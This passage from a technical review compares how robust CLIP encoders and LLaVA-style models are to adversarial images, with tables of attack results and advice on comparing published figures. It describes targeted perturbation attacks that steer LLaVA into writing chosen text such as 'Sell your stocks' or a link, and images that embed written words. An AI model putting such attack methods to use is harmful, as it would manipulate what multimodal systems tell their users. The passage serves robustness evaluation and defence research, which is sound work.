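| FARE⁴, ViT-L | 48.6 | 17.9 | 35.7 | 19.1 |
| Sim-CLIP⁴, ViT-L | 38.1 | 15.0 | 36.1 | 21.8 |
| AdvXL, ViT-H | 70.9 | 43.9 | 35.3 | 30.3 |
| AdvXL without the ImageNet stage, ViT-L | 81.0 | 53.1 | 45.3 | 37.6 |

The stronger attack, APGD-Ensemble, reduced FARE⁴'s captioning score by 63% but the pretrained ViT-L's by only 34%. On VQAv2, FARE⁴, Sim-CLIP⁴ and AdvXL's ViT-H scored within a point of each other under the single run, with the ViT-H last, but the ViT-H led the other two by 9 to 11 points under APGD-Ensemble.

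The single run uses only one reference answer, which makes the attack easier to survive. If some people answered "couch" and others "sofa", an attack that only makes "couch" less likely may leave the model answering "sofa", which still counts as correct. This and the lower numerical precision can make a model look much more robust than it is. Ordinary CLIP is undefended and should have almost no accuracy left at 8/255, but it answered 26.3% of the questions correctly under the single run.

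Stronger tests have also overturned some claims about defences. In tests by Xing and colleagues, TGA-ZSR's robustness collapsed under AutoAttack, though other groups didn't see this collapse. Reports that changing the prompt makes an ordinary multimodal model more robust had relied on a weaker test, a single APGD run. Under APGD-Ensemble, prompt changes helped mainly when the encoder was already robust.

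An attacker without the model's weights does much less damage. Malik and colleagues crafted images at 8/255 against a LLaVA with ordinary CLIP and tested them on LLaVAs with other encoders. The captioning score fell only from 117.9 to 114.1 with FARE⁴ and from 110.4 to 109.8 with AdvXL's ViT-g. But images crafted against FARE⁴ lowered ordinary CLIP's score from 126.5 to 44.9, probably because FARE⁴ started from CLIP's weights and stayed close to its features. The weights an encoder started from therefore matter even when the attacker can't see the deployed model.

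### A larger budget

To test ΔCLIP, Wang and colleagues used APGD with 5,000 iterations to try to make LLaVA write a chosen text, such as "Sell your stocks" or a link to a website. They tried each of six target texts on ten COCO images, so each success rate below comes from 60 attempts. No attack on a robust model succeeded at 4/255, so the table covers only the larger budgets.

| Model | Success at 8/255 (%) | Success at 16/255 (%) | CIDEr at 8/255 | CIDEr at 16/255 |
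|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA with ordinary CLIP | 100 | 100 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| LLaVA with TeCoA⁴ | 0 | 26.7 | 54.5 | 21.9 |
| LLaVA with FARE⁴ | 1.7 | 65.0 | 57.9 | 8.0 |
| ΔLLaVA | 1.7 | 55.0 | 103.5 | 18.3 |
| Δ²LLaVA⁴ | 0 | 20.0 | 91.3 | 41.2 |
| Δ²LLaVA⁸ | 0 | 3.3 | 94.5 | 37.0 |

Most of the defences failed when the attack budget doubled from 8/255 to 16/255. The attack succeeded in 33 of 60 attempts against ΔLLaVA, which relies only on its adversarially pretrained encoder, and in 39 of 60 against FARE⁴, a difference that could easily be chance. The encoder had provided most of the protection against weaker attacks, but adversarial instruction tuning made the larger difference at 16/255. The attack succeeded only twice against Δ²LLaVA⁸, which was trained on attacks at 8/255.

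Even Δ²LLaVA⁸ was no longer useful at 16/255. Its captioning score under the same attack fell from 107.8 at 4/255 to 37.0 at 16/255, so the attacker could ruin the caption but not choose it. The attack's fairly low success rate against TeCoA⁴ may again come from captions that ignore the image, as Wang and colleagues suspect.

The attack's success also depends on the target text. Against FARE⁴ at 16/255, the attack succeeded in 20% of attempts when the target was a command to send an email and in 90% when it was "Sell your stocks".

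In a similar test, Malik and colleagues found that targeted attacks on FARE⁴ largely succeeded at 8/255, whereas Wang and colleagues had one success in 60. Malik and colleagues ran APGD for 10,000 iterations instead of 5,000, with three target captions on 25 images. They had also retrained FARE⁴ for 336-pixel images, which have 2.25 times as many colour values to attack as the original's 224-pixel images. Nobody has separated the effects of these differences, but the disagreement shows that a success rate near zero may reflect how long the attack ran.

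### Another norm

Wang and colleagues trained the AdvXL networks only against ℓ∞ attacks, then tested them with AutoAttack under ℓ2 with ε = 2, which is smaller than the usual 3, and under ℓ1 with ε = 75. The table gives accuracies in percent. The figures in the first four rows come from Singh and colleagues, and the rest come from the AdvXL paper.

| Model | Clean | ℓ∞, 4/255 | ℓ2, 2 | ℓ1, 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
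| ConvNeXt-T | 72.4 | 48.6 | 38.0 | 14.9 |
| ConvNeXt-T + ConvStem | 72.7 | 49.5 | 48.4 | 24.5 |
| ViT-S | 69.2 | 44.0 | 37.5 | 15.1 |
| ViT-S + ConvStem | 72.5 | 48.1 | 50.4 | 26.7 |
| Swin-B | 76.2 | 56.2 | 47.9 | 23.9 |
| ConvNeXt-B + ConvStem | 75.2 | 56.3 | 49.4 | 23.6 |
| ConvNeXt-L + ConvStem | 77.0 | 57.7 | 47.0 | 22.2 |
| Same, tested at 320 pixels | 78.2 | 59.4 | 56.2 | 33.8 |
| AdvXL ViT-H | 83.9 | 69.8 | 69.8 | 46.0 |
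| AdvXL ViT-g | 83.9 | 71.0 | 70.4 | 46.7 |

ℓ∞ training carries over better to ℓ2 than to ℓ1, partly because of how much each budget lets an attacker change individual colour values. An ℓ2 budget of 2, spread evenly over a 224×224 image, moves each colour value by about 1.3 levels, well inside the four-level limit that the network trained against. The attacker gains something new only by concentrating the change on fewer values. An ℓ1 budget of 75, spread evenly, moves each value by only about an eighth of a level, so a good ℓ1 attack has to concentrate it. For example, it could turn 75 colour values from 0 to 255, a change that ℓ∞ training never produces.

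The convolutional stem, a small change to the first layers, matters much more here than it did for ℓ∞. It raised ConvNeXt-T's ℓ∞ accuracy by 0.9 points and its ℓ2 accuracy by 10.4. With the stem, the small ViT-S was more robust to ℓ1 attacks than the ConvNeXt-B, which has about four times as many parameters. Optimizing for ℓ∞ alone can reduce robustness to other attacks. In the ConvNeXt-T without the stem, the heavy augmentation that had helped under ℓ∞ lowered ℓ2 accuracy by 4.3 points and ℓ1 accuracy by 4.0.

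Test image size also affects these figures. When Singh and colleagues tested ConvNeXt-L at 320 pixels instead of 224, it gained 1.7 points under ℓ∞, but 9.2 under ℓ2 and 11.6 under ℓ1. A larger image spreads the same total change over twice as many values. AdvXL's final models finished training at 336 pixels, so the 320-pixel row is the fair comparison. ViT-g still leads that row by 14.2 points under ℓ2 and 12.9 under ℓ1, slightly more than its lead under ℓ∞.

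### Patches, written text and natural changes

None of these budgets covers an attacker who sticks a patch onto the image. A patch of 32 by 32 pixels fills about 2% of a 224-pixel image, but turning it from black to white changes the image by 3,072 in ℓ1, about 40 times the ℓ1 budget above. Accuracy under ℓ∞, ℓ2 or ℓ1 attacks therefore does not show that a model resists patches.

Written text is a particular worry for models that can read. Wang and colleagues found parts of the target sentence written in the images that their targeted attack produced against Δ²LLaVA at 16/255. The attack was not designed to produce letters, so writing the words was apparently one of the few ways left to make a robust model output them. An attacker not bound by a perturbation limit could paste the sentence in. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on images with written text might help, but they didn't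 try it.

The evidence is better for natural changes of style and source. ΔCLIP handles these about as well as OpenAI's undefended CLIP, while the fine-tuned encoders, FARE⁴ and TeCoA⁴, do worse. On the paintings and cartoons of ImageNet-R, ΔCLIP classified 91.3% of clean images correctly, compared with 89.1% for OpenAI's CLIP, 80.2% for FARE⁴ and 74.4% for TeCoA⁴. On ImageNet-V2, a newly collected set of ordinary photographs, ΔCLIP reached 66.7%, compared with 70.9% for OpenAI's CLIP and 62.2% for FARE⁴. Neither set includes blur, snow or other computer-generated corruption.

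### How to compare published figures

FARE⁴ has at least three published captioning scores on COCO at 8/255. Malik and colleagues give 48.6 and 17.9 for their two attacks, and Wang and colleagues give 30.4 for a multi-stage attack like APGD-Ensemble. Five things are worth checking before putting figures from different papers side by side:

- The budget. Much work on CLIP trains and tests at 1/255, while ImageNet classifiers usually face 4/255. AdvFLYP, for example, lost most of its robustness between the two, so a lead at the smaller budget says little about the larger one.
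- The attack. Singh and colleagues found that one targeted APGD attack came within about one or two points of full AutoAttack on ImageNet classifiers, so a test that omits the other attacks can still be informative. Plain PGD is riskier. The row for the undefended model is a quick check, because it should be close to zero.
- The image sample. Research groups often test on different random images from the same dataset. For an accuracy near 50%, chance alone gives a margin of about 3 points either way with 1,000 images and 4.4 with 500. Differences between models tested on the same images are more reliable.
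- The resolution. AdvXL's ViT-H has 68.2% under PGD-20 in one table and 69.8% under the stronger AutoAttack in another. The second figure is for a model with an extra training stage at 336 pixels, on a different set of test images.
- The model size. Malik and colleagues chose the pretrained ViT-L for their main experiments because it matches the size of CLIP, FARE⁴ and Sim-CLIP⁴. The ΔCLIP comparisons lack such a match.

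Even with all five held constant, the task can reverse a ranking. Wang and colleagues tested the same TeCoA⁴ and FARE⁴ weights, both ViT-Ls, in several ways:

| Test | TeCoA⁴ | FARE⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet zero-shot accuracy at 4/255 (%) | 42.5 | 35.4 |
| VQAv2 accuracy at 4/255 (%) | 31.3 | 30.5 |
| COCO captioning at 4/255 (CIDEr) | 41.1 | 52.8 |
| COCO captioning, clean (CIDEr) | 94.0 | 106.8 |

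TeCoA⁴ leads on ImageNet, which fits its training on ImageNet's class names, while FARE⁴ leads on captioning. FARE⁴'s captioning lead is 11.7 points under attack and 12.8 points on clean images, so it seems to come from better captions in general, with little extra resistance to the attack.
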